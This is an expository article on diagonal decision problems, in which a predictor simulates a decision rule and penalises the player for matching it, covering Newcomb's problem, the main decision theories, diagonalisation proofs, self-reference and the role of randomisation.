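# Diagonal decision problems: when a predictor penalises an agent for matching a simulation of its own decision rule

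## Predictors, simulations and deterministic agents

In a diagonal decision problem, a predictor works out what some decision procedure would do in that same problem, then penalises the player for doing the same. For example, a player may take one of two closed boxes. Before the player arrives, the predictor simulates the player in exactly this situation and puts $100 in the box that the simulation did not choose. If the player is a computer program and the simulation is a faithful copy of it, both choose the same box, so the money is always in the other one. The program gets nothing, although a passer-by who knew which box the copy chose could get the $100.

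Diagonal decision problems belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its acts will bring. Much of that study compares decision rules, which are procedures that take a description of a problem and return an act, or probabilities over acts. The predictor, which comes from an older and much better known puzzle, forecasts an agent's act and then sets the payoffs. It can be a person, but in most of the cases that matter here it is a program that runs other programs. Anyone who knows a rule in full can try to build a diagonal problem against it, and it is not obvious whether the resulting loss is a fault in the rule or only a misfortune for whoever follows it.

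### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a strong record has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a predictor whose forecasts have been correct 99% of the time. In the online essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor is a visiting superintelligence called Omega that has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Many writers on the subject also call the predictor Omega.

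| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that the boxes are already full or empty, and taking both pays $1,000 more either way. The case for one-boxing is that a good predictor is rarely wrong, so players who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and those who take both with $1,000. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. He would take both boxes in any version that someone could stage today.

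Writers also disagree about how accurate the predictor has to be. Nozick thought near-certainty was crucial, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate. Neal doubts that they would. The arithmetic offers some support for his view, since with these payoffs one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Newcomb's predictor pays out when it makes one particular forecast, so a player does better the more reliably they leave the $1,000 behind. In the $100 problem, the predictor puts the money in whichever option it predicts the player will not choose, so an accurately simulated player gains nothing by reliably choosing either option.

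### Prediction by running a program

Neal describes a predictor that uses only statistics. It sorts players into categories, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and forecasts that each player will do what most earlier players in the category did. Such a predictor could beat chance by enough to make the two arguments conflict. But this method can reveal the forecast to the player. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she is, and knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty, which removes the puzzle.

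Running the player's own program avoids that leak, since the player can then learn the forecast only by working out what the player's own program will do. It also takes the mystery out of accurate prediction. When the player is a program, anyone with a computer can stage Newcomb's problem:

1. Write a program that reads a description of the two boxes and returns either "one" or "both".
2. Write a second program that takes the first as its input, runs it on the description, and fills the opaque box according to the answer.
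3. Run the first program again, this time for real, and pay out what it takes.

The forecast comes before the decision, and nothing travels backwards in time. The two answers agree because both runs carry out the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the player to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If one calculator sometimes errs, the match is no longer certain, but one display is still good evidence about the other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument about human players in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He argues that the player also exists inside the predictor's simulation, so the player's decision can influence what the opaque box holds. He adds that it is no stranger for one's free will to influence the simulation's output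 than to influence the output of one's own brain.

Such a predictor is only a thought experiment when the player is a person. Neal argues that it could get close to perfect accuracy only by simulating the player's thoughts, which is impossible with present technology and may always be. The simulation would also have to include the player's surroundings, including any coins the player might flip. A program is far easier to predict, because a predictor that has its code and everything the code reads needs only enough computing time to run it.

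### Deterministic agents and mixed choices

A program that starts from the same stored state and receives the same input returns the same output every time, on any machine. So if the predictor runs a copy of the player's program with the same stored state and input, the copy does what the player does. A deterministic agent is one whose program, stored state and input together determine its act.

The definition must include both stored state and input. A program that saves a note after each run may act differently on the next one, so a faithful simulation has to copy the note as well as the code. A program that reads the clock has the time as an input, so if the predictor runs the copy at noon and the player chooses at one o'clock, the predictor must give the copy the later time. Once the predictor has matched all of this, its forecast cannot be wrong. This is the player's only difficulty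 in the two-box case, and a cleverer program would do no better because the predictor would simulate that program too.

Chance might help. A *pure* choice selects one act, while a *mixed* choice assigns probabilities to the acts, say one half to each box, and lets a random draw select one. A predictor may know those probabilities exactly and still get the act wrong. In Neal's illustration from Newcomb's problem, half of the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that always identifies a player's group and forecasts that player's more likely act is right 80% of the time. No better forecast is available unless the predictor can foresee the random draws.

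Whether randomising helps the player therefore depends on where the draw comes from. Neal imagines a player who decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She has never added them up, so the result is as good as random to her, but a detailed enough simulation of her thoughts would reach the same answer. Simulating a program would likewise reproduce any "random" numbers it computes from a stored starting value. For a mixed choice to escape a predictor that runs the player's program, the player needs independent random bits, which the predictor can neither read nor reproduce.

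Nozick stipulated that, in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that the player will randomise. Neal sees no good reason for this restriction, and compares it to a rule that empties the box for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. He also thinks the restriction seldom matters there, because the usual arguments lead a player to prefer either one box or two, and a player with a preference has no reason to randomise. The $100 case gives the agent no such preference, so we have to settle who may randomise, and with what.

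### How the main theories evaluate an act

A decision theory is a standard for ranking acts, and a program that applies the standard is one example of a decision rule. The three theories that matter most here are evidential, causal and functional decision theory. On the usual reading of Newcomb's problem, the causal theory recommends taking both boxes and the other two recommend taking only one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) provides the notation for the evidential and causal theories, in which *U* stands for utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. In the sums below, one dollar counts as one unit of utility.

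*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks an act *a* by E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the utility the agent should expect given the information that it performs *a*. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing has an expected utility of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks an act by E(*U*(*a*)), the expected utility if an intervention set the act to *a* and left unchanged everything the act does not cause. The forecast has already been made, so a CDT agent assigns the same probability *p* to the box being full under either act. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any *p*, so the agent takes both boxes.

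Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory* (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ranks the possible outputs by what would follow if the function returned them. An FDT agent supposes that anything else that computes the function, or accurately represents it, returns the same output, including the predictor's model of the player. The agent therefore compares taking only the opaque box when it is very probably full with taking both boxes when the opaque one is very probably empty, and takes only the opaque box.

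EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons. An EDT agent takes one box because doing so is evidence that the opaque box contains the money. An FDT agent reasons that its act and the forecast depend on the same function, and asks what that function should return.

Neal argues that a CDT agent should also take one box if the predictor works by simulating the player's thoughts and such a simulation would be conscious. The player then cannot tell whether she is the real player or the simulated one, and if she is the simulated one, her choice causes the box to be full or empty. The textbook conclusion that CDT agents take both boxes assumes that the agent is sure it is not inside the predictor's simulation.

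Two relatives of FDT appear throughout the literature on diagonal problems, and both give the same recommendation as FDT in Newcomb's problem. An agent that follows *timeless decision theory* (TDT), an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it runs, of every instance of that computation, and of every other computation that depends on it. Gary Drescher asked Yudkowsky what "depends" means here, and reports his answer in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. One computation depends on another if supposing different outputs for the second would, at least in some cases, permit new inferences about the output of the first. A simulation of the agent clearly meets this condition. A simulation of a slightly different agent may or may not, and people have disagreed at length about such cases.

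In *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* credits to Nesov and Dai, the agent chooses a mapping from every possible input to an output, then follows it for the input it receives. In UDT's usual form, as *Identity and quining in UDT* describes, the agent identifies itself in the world by its source code, so whatever runs that code counts as the agent. For the purposes of the decision, a predictor that runs the code to make its forecast is therefore another place where the agent acts.

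### Where the subject was discussed

Philosophers had written about predictors who punish the predicted act long before anyone proposed TDT or UDT. Their standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man must choose a city to flee to, while Death, who predicts such choices very well, waits in the city he expects the man to choose. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) treats the case as a relative of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is always an adversary.

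The version with a simulated decision rule was developed on LessWrong, an online forum where TDT and UDT had many supporters. By May 2012 a user called drnickbone had posted *Problematic Problems for TDT*. TDT and related theories were meant to do better than CDT when another party can read or predict the agent's decisions, but the post described such problems in which a TDT agent does worse than a CDT agent. In these problems, the predictor simulates a TDT agent no matter who is playing. A TDT player has to treat the simulation's choice as its own, while a CDT player can work out what the simulation did and take advantage of it. Readers soon objected that a predictor could do this to any decision rule, and asked what they could learn from the specific examples.

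*Identity and quining in UDT* followed on 17 March 2015 with a similar case against UDT. ("Quining" is a programmer's term for a program obtaining its own source code.) The predictor fills the boxes as in Newcomb's problem, but according to what a UDT agent would do in the player's place. A UDT player one-boxes and receives $1,000,000, while a CDT player takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000. A commenter on the post gives the problem in its general form, under the name "diagonal". The agent chooses from a finite set of acts. Omega simulates XDT, the post's label for the correct decision theory, whatever that is, and penalises the agent if and only if its act equals XDT's. The simulated rule need not be the correct one, so XDT can stand for whichever rule the predictor simulates. The commenter concedes that the problem is a real concern for deterministic agents and proposes independent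 random bits as a solution, because if XDT picks every act with equal probability, no other rule can do better.

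## How a diagonal problem is built

The general form of the problem came out of an exchange below *Identity and quining in UDT*. A reader called KnaveOfAllTrades objected that anyone can make any decision rule look bad, for example by imagining a world in which a proton beam destroys every computer that starts to run it. The reply was that the beam strikes before the agent has done anything, so the agent is punished for the rule it runs and not for what it decides. In a decision-determined problem, the payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do. The diagonal problem was offered in the same reply as a version of the proton beam that meets this condition. The predictor runs XDT and compares the result with the player's act, without ever inspecting the player's program.

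### The payoffs

Let *A* be a finite set of acts with at least two members, and let *D* be the full text of the problem, which the predictor gives to XDT and also to the player. XDT(*D*) is the act that XDT returns after reading *D*. The payoff for an act *a* is then:

*u*(*a*) = −*c* if *a* = XDT(*D*), and *u*(*a*) = 0 otherwise.

The penalty *c* can be any positive amount, and in the examples below it is $100. A program that stages the problem needs only a few lines:

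```
def diagonal_problem(player):
    forecast = XDT(D)      # the predictor runs XDT on the problem
    act = player(D)        # the player reads the same text
    if act == forecast:
        return -100
    else:
        return 0
```

The two runs could come in either order, since neither uses the other's result. The program pays out only after both have finished.

A diagonal problem can use a prize instead of a penalty. Suppose there are two boxes and the predictor puts $100 in the one that XDT did not choose. A player who matches XDT gets nothing instead of losing $100, and a player who differs gets $100 instead of nothing. Both payoffs are $100 higher, so the comparison between players doesn't change.

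### Why a deterministic rule loses its own problem

Assume that XDT is deterministic, that the predictor's copy starts from the same stored state as the player, and that XDT does return an act when it reads *D*, as opposed to running forever. The proof takes four steps:

1. The predictor runs XDT on *D* and gets some act *x*.
2. A player who follows XDT reads the same text from the same starting state. Since XDT is deterministic, this player also returns *x*.
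3. The player's act equals the forecast, so the player loses $100.
4. *A* has at least two members, so it contains some act *y* other than *x*. A rule that returns *y* whatever it reads does not match the forecast, and loses nothing.

It makes no difference how XDT arrives at *x*, even if it understands the problem perfectly. Suppose the acts are "left" and "right", and XDT provisionally settles on left, notices that the copy will have done the same, and switches to right. The copy went through the same steps and also switched, and this holds however many times XDT reconsiders.

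A rule can beat XDT on this problem without reasoning about it. If there are ten acts, there are ten constant rules, each of which always returns a different one of those acts, and nine of them avoid the penalty. These rules are terrible for most purposes, and each has its own diagonal problem, in which the predictor runs that rule and penalises the act it returns.

The proof assumes so little about XDT that it covers every deterministic rule that returns an act on its own diagonal problem. Each of these rules earns $100 less on that problem than some very simple rival, so no deterministic rule does best on every diagonal problem. Manfred, another reader of *Identity and quining in UDT*, calls this a constructive proof that every decision algorithm loses somewhere. It is constructive because it supplies the losing problem as well as showing that one exists. But the rival in step 4 varies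 with XDT, so the proof does not identify a rule that is better than all the others. It also does not settle whether the loss is a fault in XDT, which depends on what one thinks a fair problem is.

### The diagonal in the table

The name "diagonal" comes from arranging rules and problems in a table. An example uses two acts, left and right, and three rules. *Always-left* and *Always-right* do what their names suggest. *Switcher* reads the problem's text to find which rule the predictor runs, runs that rule on the problem, and returns the other act. If that rule is Switcher, it returns left without running anything.

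Switcher has a precedent in the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*. A commenter there observes that an agent with a different rule and enough computing power could run XDT to work out what the predictor had done. The agent would not loop forever, because the program it runs is not its own.

Each row of the table is a rule, and each column is the problem in which the predictor runs the rule named at the top.

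| Player's rule | Predictor runs Always-left | Predictor runs Always-right | Predictor runs Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-left | **left, −$100** | left, $0 | left, −$100 |
| Always-right | right, $0 | **right, −$100** | right, $0 |
| Switcher | right, $0 | left, $0 | **left, −$100** |

The bold entries on the diagonal show each rule's result in the problem built around it, and all of them are losses. Always-left also loses in the problem built around Switcher, because it happens to return the same act as Switcher there. The proton beam would not have penalised Always-left, which is a different program from Switcher, but the diagonal problem penalises the act no matter which rule produced it.

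Changing each bold entry to the opposite act turns the diagonal from left, right, left into right, left, right. A rule with that row would lose nothing in any of the three problems. None of the three rules has it, because it differs from Always-left's row in the first column, from Always-right's in the second and from Switcher's in the third.

A programmer can easily supply the missing row by copying Switcher under a new name, Switcher 2, and having it check for that name instead. In the problem built around Switcher, Switcher 2 does not recognise the rule as its own, so it runs Switcher, gets left and returns right. It also returns the correct act in the other two columns. But the table now needs a fourth column, in which the predictor runs Switcher 2. There Switcher 2 recognises itself, returns left and loses $100.

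### The comparison with Cantor, Turing and Gödel

Georg Cantor used this method in 1891 to show that no list, even an infinite one, contains every infinite sequence of two symbols. Given any list of such sequences, we can build a new one whose first symbol differs from the first symbol of the first sequence, whose second symbol differs from the second symbol of the second, and so on down the diagonal. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place, so it cannot be on the list.

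Cantor's argument applies to decision rules almost unchanged. A program is a finite text, so all programs can be put in one infinite list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. The rules in the table are the deterministic programs on this list that return left or right on every problem, and each has its own diagonal problem. To escape the penalty in all of these problems, a rule would have to return the altered diagonal, which no rule in the table does. So again, no deterministic rule can do best on every diagonal problem. Adding more rules to the table never helps, because each one adds its own diagonal problem as a new column.

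Alan Turing's 1936 argument resembles the problem in a different way, because it involves a forecast of what a program will do. The textbook form starts by assuming that a program H can tell whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. A second program could then use H to forecast its own behaviour and do the opposite. If H forecasts that the second program will stop, it runs forever, and if H forecasts that it will run forever, it stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

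In Turing's argument, the program whose behaviour H forecasts receives the forecast and does the opposite. An agent in a diagonal problem never sees the forecast, and the forecast is correct. XDT does exactly what the predictor's copy did and loses $100 for it. This involves no contradiction, and anyone can write and run both programs. If the predictor announced its forecast before the player chose, a player could make every announcement false by doing the opposite, as in Turing's argument.

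The analogy with Cantor's argument also has limits. Cantor's altered sequence is not on the list, but the rule that beats XDT in XDT's own problem can be an ordinary one already on it, such as Always-right. No rule on the list escapes the penalty in every column. Cantor's argument also requires each cell of the table to hold one definite symbol. A rule that returns probabilities has no single act for the predictor to copy, so randomising can be a remedy.

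Readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* mostly compared the problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true sentence of arithmetic unproved. One can add that sentence as an axiom, but the larger set has its own unprovable sentence. A commenter argues that decision theories are in the same position. One can extend TDT with an instruction to do the right thing in the problem that defeats it, but another problem will defeat the extended theory, and no computable theory can contain the right instruction for all such problems. Switcher 2 is a small example.

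Another participant doubts that the comparison is exact, because a Gödel sentence requires more than self-reference and it is not obvious that these decision problems have the same structure. This doubt seems reasonable, but the result about deterministic rules does not depend on the comparison, because the four-step proof doesn't use Gödel's theorem.

### How a problem can refer to itself

The text *D* describes a game in which the predictor runs XDT on *D*. This looks hard to write down, because if *D* quotes the text that XDT reads, it must contain a complete quotation of itself, which must contain another, and so on without end.

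Programmers have a standard way round this, which is to have the text contain instructions for rebuilding itself. For a diagonal problem it could go as follows:

1. Write a template with one blank in it: "The predictor takes the template ____, fills its blank with a quotation of that same template, runs XDT on the resulting text, and fines the player $100 for returning the same act."
2. Put a quotation of the whole template, blank included, into the template's own blank. Call the completed text *D*.
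3. Now follow the instructions in *D*. The predictor takes the template and fills its blank with a quotation of the template. The result is *D*, so the predictor runs XDT on *D*.

The completed text is finite, and only about twice as long as the template. Quines, which are programs that print their own source code, use the same trick. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that the trick always works. If a program could do some task when given its own source code as an extra input, then another program can do the same task on its own source code without being given it. A diagonal problem can therefore refer to "this problem", because there is a text in which the phrase has an exact meaning.

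An easier method in practice is for the programmer to save the description in a file. The description includes an instruction for the predictor to open that file and pass its contents to XDT. The phrase "this problem" then refers to the file's contents.

XDT may use quining, as UDT does, to recognise a copy of itself in the problem. A reply in *Identity and quining in UDT* explains that such an agent cannot predict its act in advance, but it can infer that the copy computes the same function. In a diagonal problem this inference is correct but does not help XDT choose. XDT can conclude that its act will match the forecast whether it goes left or right. It expects to lose $100 either way, so it can break the tie arbitrarily, for example by alphabetical order.

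Game theorists have studied problems that are more circular than this. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read one another's source code before they play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the players are programs of this kind, each one's act may depend on the other's. The paper uses provability logic, the logic of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to construct programs that cooperate with each other even when their source code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. A diagonal problem is simpler because the dependence runs only one way. The payoff depends on XDT's act, but XDT can choose its act before the payoff is determined.

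### Whether XDT returns an act at all

The proof assumed that XDT halts on *D*, and some rules would not. Suppose XDT tries to learn the forecast by repeating the predictor's calculation, which means running XDT on *D*. That run starts another run of XDT on *D*, and so on, so no run ever finishes. The predictor never finishes either, because it is waiting for the outermost run to return an act. A participant in the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT* raises this possibility for a simulated CDT agent, and admits they hadn't specified what the predictor should do if it happens.

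One answer is to give the rule a time limit. Another commenter suggests starting from a procedure X that can be stopped at any moment and always has a decision ready. Each time allowance *t* then gives a separate rule, X-*t*. All of these rules halt, so each has a diagonal problem and loses it. The predictor needs a little more time than *t* because it must run X-*t* to the end. A rival with that much time can also run X-*t* and then return a different act. The rival could also be a rule like Always-right, which needs hardly any time.

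Without a limit, a rule might give good answers to most problems and run forever on its own diagonal problem. One participant thinks this is the best a computable rule can hope for. It technically avoids the proof, since XDT(*D*) has no value and there is no act to penalise. But a player who never answers is hardly better off, because the game never ends and the player can't collect a prize. The same participant adds that a predictor who could tell that the rule would never halt could penalise it for that. Turing's result means that no program can recognise every case of non-halting, though a predictor might still recognise it in a particular rule whose code is simple enough to analyse.

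A predictor that is an ordinary program could not simulate an agent that can compute things no ordinary program can. So the result covers decision rules that someone could implement with finite resources, provided the predictor has enough resources to run them.

### The objection that "this problem" is ill-defined

In the problems that drnickbone posted in 2012, the predictor's announcement begins "Before you entered the room, I ran a simulation of this problem". A reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* complained that the description "needs some serious mathematics underneath it". The simulation takes the problem as its input, and its outcome is part of the problem, so the problem is defined by an equation in which it appears on both sides. The reader saw nothing in the English wording to show that this equation has a solution. Gödel had to construct self-reference in arithmetic and could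 not just assume it was possible.

The replier argued that the problem is well specified because the agent is not told its own output in advance, so both the simulated run and the real one can finish in finite time. The replier offered to write a program for the predictor and its surroundings to match any given agent program. Another participant sketched the code, in which the simulated TDT agent and the player are both functions that receive the source code of a payoff function and are meant to maximise its value. The player's function could be as short as "return 2".

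The reply seems right, provided that XDT halts. The template or the saved file provides the construction that the objector asked for, and no equation needs solving, because the computation runs in one direction, from the text to XDT's act to the payoffs. A later exchange in the thread also turns to halting. One participant presumes that TDT settles on an answer to questions about TDT, but is unsure whether anyone has proved it. Another answers that there are several formal versions of UDT, with proofs that the programs halt and return the correct answer. Those proofs cover only those versions. If a theory exists only as a description in English, it is still an open question whether it halts and what the predictor is supposed to run.

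A related complaint is that if the predictor always tells the truth, its announcement must also be true when the simulated agent hears it. That would require an earlier simulation in which an agent heard the same announcement, and another before that, and so on forever. Commenters proposed several rewordings. The predictor could begin by saying "You may be one of my simulations", or it could say that the boxes hold what they would hold if it had presented the problem to a TDT agent. Either statement is true for both the simulated agent and the real one.

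The simulation also does not need to contain a working game. The predictor needs only the act that the simulated agent returns, so it can stop the run at that point and leave the simulated boxes empty. In the pseudocode, the predictor calls XDT on the text *D* and does not call the whole function `diagonal_problem` again, so there is one simulated run and one real one.

### The named-rule and own-copy versions

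In the named-rule version described so far, the predictor runs XDT regardless of who is playing, so it needs a particular program to run. But TDT, for example, is a theory, and different programmers might implement it in ways that do not always give the same decision. *Problematic Problems for TDT* raises the possibility that simulating "a TDT agent" is ambiguous, because there may be no single TDT algorithm. It suggests that the predictor could remove the ambiguity by publishing the simulated agent's source code. Other agents would then outperform each implementation of TDT, but the problem would be different for each implementation.

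In the own-copy version, the predictor simulates whoever is playing. The program needs only one change, in the line that makes the forecast:

```
def own_copy_problem(player):
    forecast = player(D)   # the predictor runs the player's own program
    act = player(D)
    if act == forecast:
        return -100
    else:
        return 0
```

Here *D* is a text that describes this new game. A deterministic player returns the same act in both lines, so the test always succeeds and the player always loses $100. It does not matter what the player's rule is, or which act it returns. The three rules from the earlier table compare as follows:

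| Player's rule | Named-rule version, predictor runs Switcher | Own-copy version |
|---|---|---|
| Always-left | −$100 | −$100 |
| Always-right | $0 | −$100 |
| Switcher | −$100 | −$100 |

The $100 game with two closed boxes is an own-copy problem. It comes from a comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, where it is labelled "Problem 3". The commenter calls it a standard diagonal construction and notes that the difficulty would disappear if the predictor simulated some other agent that the player could also predict. That change would make it a named-rule problem in which the named agent is not the player.

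A player who follows XDT loses the same amount in the own-copy version as in the named-rule version built around XDT, because the predictor runs the same program in both. The versions differ only in how a different player would have done. In the named-rule version, Always-right faces the same problem as Switcher and can do better by giving a different answer. In the own-copy version, replacing Switcher with Always-right also changes the simulation, so Always-right loses as much as Switcher did.

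An argument that one deterministic rule is worse than another has to use the named-rule version, because every deterministic program leaves Problem 3 with nothing. TDT's failure to win money there doesn't show that it is defective, since a CDT program also gets nothing. Another commenter in the thread similarly argues that if the player cannot be unpredictable, a TDT agent does as well as possible in Problem 3, even with $100 nearby. A passer-by could collect the money only by not being the player, since the predictor simulates anyone who plays.

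The own-copy version is nonetheless the one with familiar counterparts. A commenter gives the examples of a thief who tries to guess the combination somebody chose for a safe, and a pursuer who posts guards on the route a fugitive seems likely to take. In both cases, the opponent tries to model the person they are actually up against, and would do so however that person chose. Another commenter describes the problems as a kind of reversed Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent gets a reward only if it and its opponent play differently, so any agent does badly against itself. Two copies of a program can do well in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because if one cooperates, so does the other. In the own-copy problem, the player loses the money because its copy makes the same choice, and it can avoid this only if its two runs can come out differently.

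## When the copy must match, and how chance breaks the match

An agent's simulated run and its real run are certain to return the same act when five conditions hold:

1. The predictor runs the same program as the player.
2. Both runs start from the same stored state.
3. Both runs receive the same input.
4. The predictor has enough computing power to finish its run.
5. The player has no independent random bits.

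These conditions apply to every player in the own-copy version, but only to players who follow XDT in the named-rule version, since anyone else runs a different program from the one simulated. Dropping a condition makes a mismatch possible but doesn't guarantee one.

### An imperfect copy

The match can fail if the predictor runs the wrong program. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to simulate another, and note that the simulated player might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. In the own-copy game, a cheat could hand over Always-left and then play Always-right. This breaks the match only because the two programs choose different acts, so the acts would still match if the cheat played a different program that also goes left.

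The stored state matters for a program that counts its own runs and goes left on odd-numbered runs and right on even-numbered ones. If the predictor runs it on the player's machine and doesn't reset the counter, the simulated run is number 1 and goes left, while the real run is number 2 and goes right, so the player avoids the penalty every time. If the predictor resets the counter, both runs are number 1 and go left, so the predictor penalises the player.

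A program can also avoid the penalty every time if anything in its input shows which run is real, because it can then go left when simulated and right when real. The approach of Kovařík and colleagues relies on simulated agents being unable to tell simulation from reality. They warn that this may be hard to achieve as situations become more complicated and AI agents more capable.

A predictor can prevent all these failures by copying the code, the state and the input exactly. It can do less about a player with more computing power than it has, or with a source of randomness it cannot access.

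### Out-computing the predictor

Suppose the predictor runs the player's program for one million steps and forecasts "left" if the program has not finished by then. A program that counts to two million and then goes right avoids the penalty every time, without any randomness.

That program needs the predictor's time limit and default forecast. A player with the predictor's code can find the forecast by running that code. The simulated predictor runs a copy of the player, which in turn simulates the predictor, but this nesting ends because the predictor stops the copy after one million steps. The simulated predictor then forecasts "left", so the player goes right.

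In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir_Nesov (2012) describes a "diagonal step" in which the agent simulates the predictor to see whether it reaches a conclusion about the agent, and if it does, acts against that conclusion. Turing's argument about halting uses the same step. Nesov notes that the step also works against ordinary predictors if the agent knows how they work and has the computing power to anticipate them. A predictor that announces only what it can prove may make no forecast at all, rather than a wrong one.

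The advantage goes to whoever can compute for longer. If the player must answer within five million steps and the predictor can simulate ten million, the predictor can always run the copy until it finishes, and the copy is again certain to match the player.

Nesov also has agents take the diagonal step against their own reasoning. Some versions of UDT choose by searching for proofs about what each act would lead to. This can go wrong if the agent proves too early which act it will choose. Suppose it could prove, in Newcomb's problem, that it will take both boxes. The statement "if I take one box, I get $0" would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is always true. The agent might rely on this statement and take both boxes, which makes the first half false.

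Nesov's remedy is for the agent to watch the first *N* steps of its own search and do the opposite of any act it proves it will choose. If the agent's reasoning is sound, no such proof can appear in those steps, because the agent would then do the opposite and make the proof's conclusion false. *N* must be large enough to cover the proofs that the agent does want to find. A commenter, endoself, objects that changing *N* also changes the agent's program, and so might lengthen the proofs about it. Nesov accepts that this is possible for some designs.

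Being unpredictable is not always an advantage. In a version of Newcomb's problem that LessWrong writers call "agent simulates predictor", a powerful agent faces a weak predictor. The agent can work out the forecast, and it seems it will then take both boxes whatever the forecast was. Even a weak predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Nesov suggests a way for the agent to avoid learning the forecast too early while staying predictable, but leaves proving that it works as an open problem. In a diagonal problem the player has no reason to do this, because it wants the forecast to be wrong.

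### Pseudorandom numbers and copied seeds

A player without superior computing power needs randomness, which programs usually get from a pseudorandom generator. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) define a cryptographic pseudorandom generator as a deterministic algorithm that turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. Because the algorithm is deterministic, anyone who has the seed can produce the same string.

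A pseudorandom generator does not break the match if the copy has the same seed. Suppose the player's generator multiplies the seed by 5, adds 3, and takes the remainder after dividing by 16. The player goes left if the result is below 8 and right otherwise. With a seed of 7, the sum is 38 and the remainder is 6, so the player and a copy with the same seed both go left. A cryptographic generator would produce numbers that look far more random, but they would still be the same in both runs.

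Whether chance can break the match depends on when the program gets its seed, and from where. If the program draws the seed before the predictor copies it, the seed is part of the stored state, so the copy has it too. A seed taken from the clock is part of the input, so the copy can also have it. The two runs are independent only if the player draws the seed after the copying, from a source the predictor can neither read nor reproduce.

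A hidden seed can still be too short. If the toy generator uses each result as its next seed, its choices depend only on the first seed's remainder after division by 16. That leaves effectively sixteen seeds, and a predictor who had watched five choices could work out which one the player had. Budinich and Fortnow analyse this problem in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose one player has fewer than *n*(1 − γ) random bits for *n* rounds, where γ is between 0 and 1. An opponent with unlimited computing power can list every possible result of that player's coin flips, cross out those that disagree with the play so far, and bet with the majority of the rest. This earns the opponent at least γ points per round on average. Over 100 rounds, a player with fewer than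 50 random bits loses an average of at least half a point per round, or about three rounds in four.

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend the result to every repeated two-player zero-sum game in which players need to randomise. The number of random bits they need grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If an opponent can reconstruct a player's small supply of random bits, the player's strategy becomes "effectively deterministic".

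These results change if the opponent's computing power is limited. Budinich and Fortnow show that players restricted to efficient programs can come very close to an equilibrium with far fewer random bits if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. If they do, a fairly short secret seed can serve for many rounds against an ordinary computer. For a single diagonal problem with two acts, one secret random bit is enough.

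### The gain from chance when all acts are equally good

A predictor can be right every time only if the agent is deterministic or the predictor has access to the agent's random bits. Otherwise, the agent's gain depends on how evenly it divides probability among its options.

Take the own-copy version with *n* acts and a penalty of $100. The player chooses act *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The copy uses the same probabilities but makes its own independent draw, so both choose act *i* with probability *pᵢ*². Adding these up gives the chance of a match:

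P(match) = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *pₙ*²

Because the probabilities sum to 1, this can also be written as:

P(match) = 1/*n* + (*p*₁ − 1/*n*)² + … + (*pₙ* − 1/*n*)²

The squares cannot be negative, so the chance of a match is at least 1/*n*, and it equals 1/*n* only when every act is equally likely. With two acts, the average loss is $100 for a deterministic player, $58 for a player who goes left with probability 0.7, and $50 for a player who tosses a fair coin. With ten equally likely acts, the average loss falls to $10.

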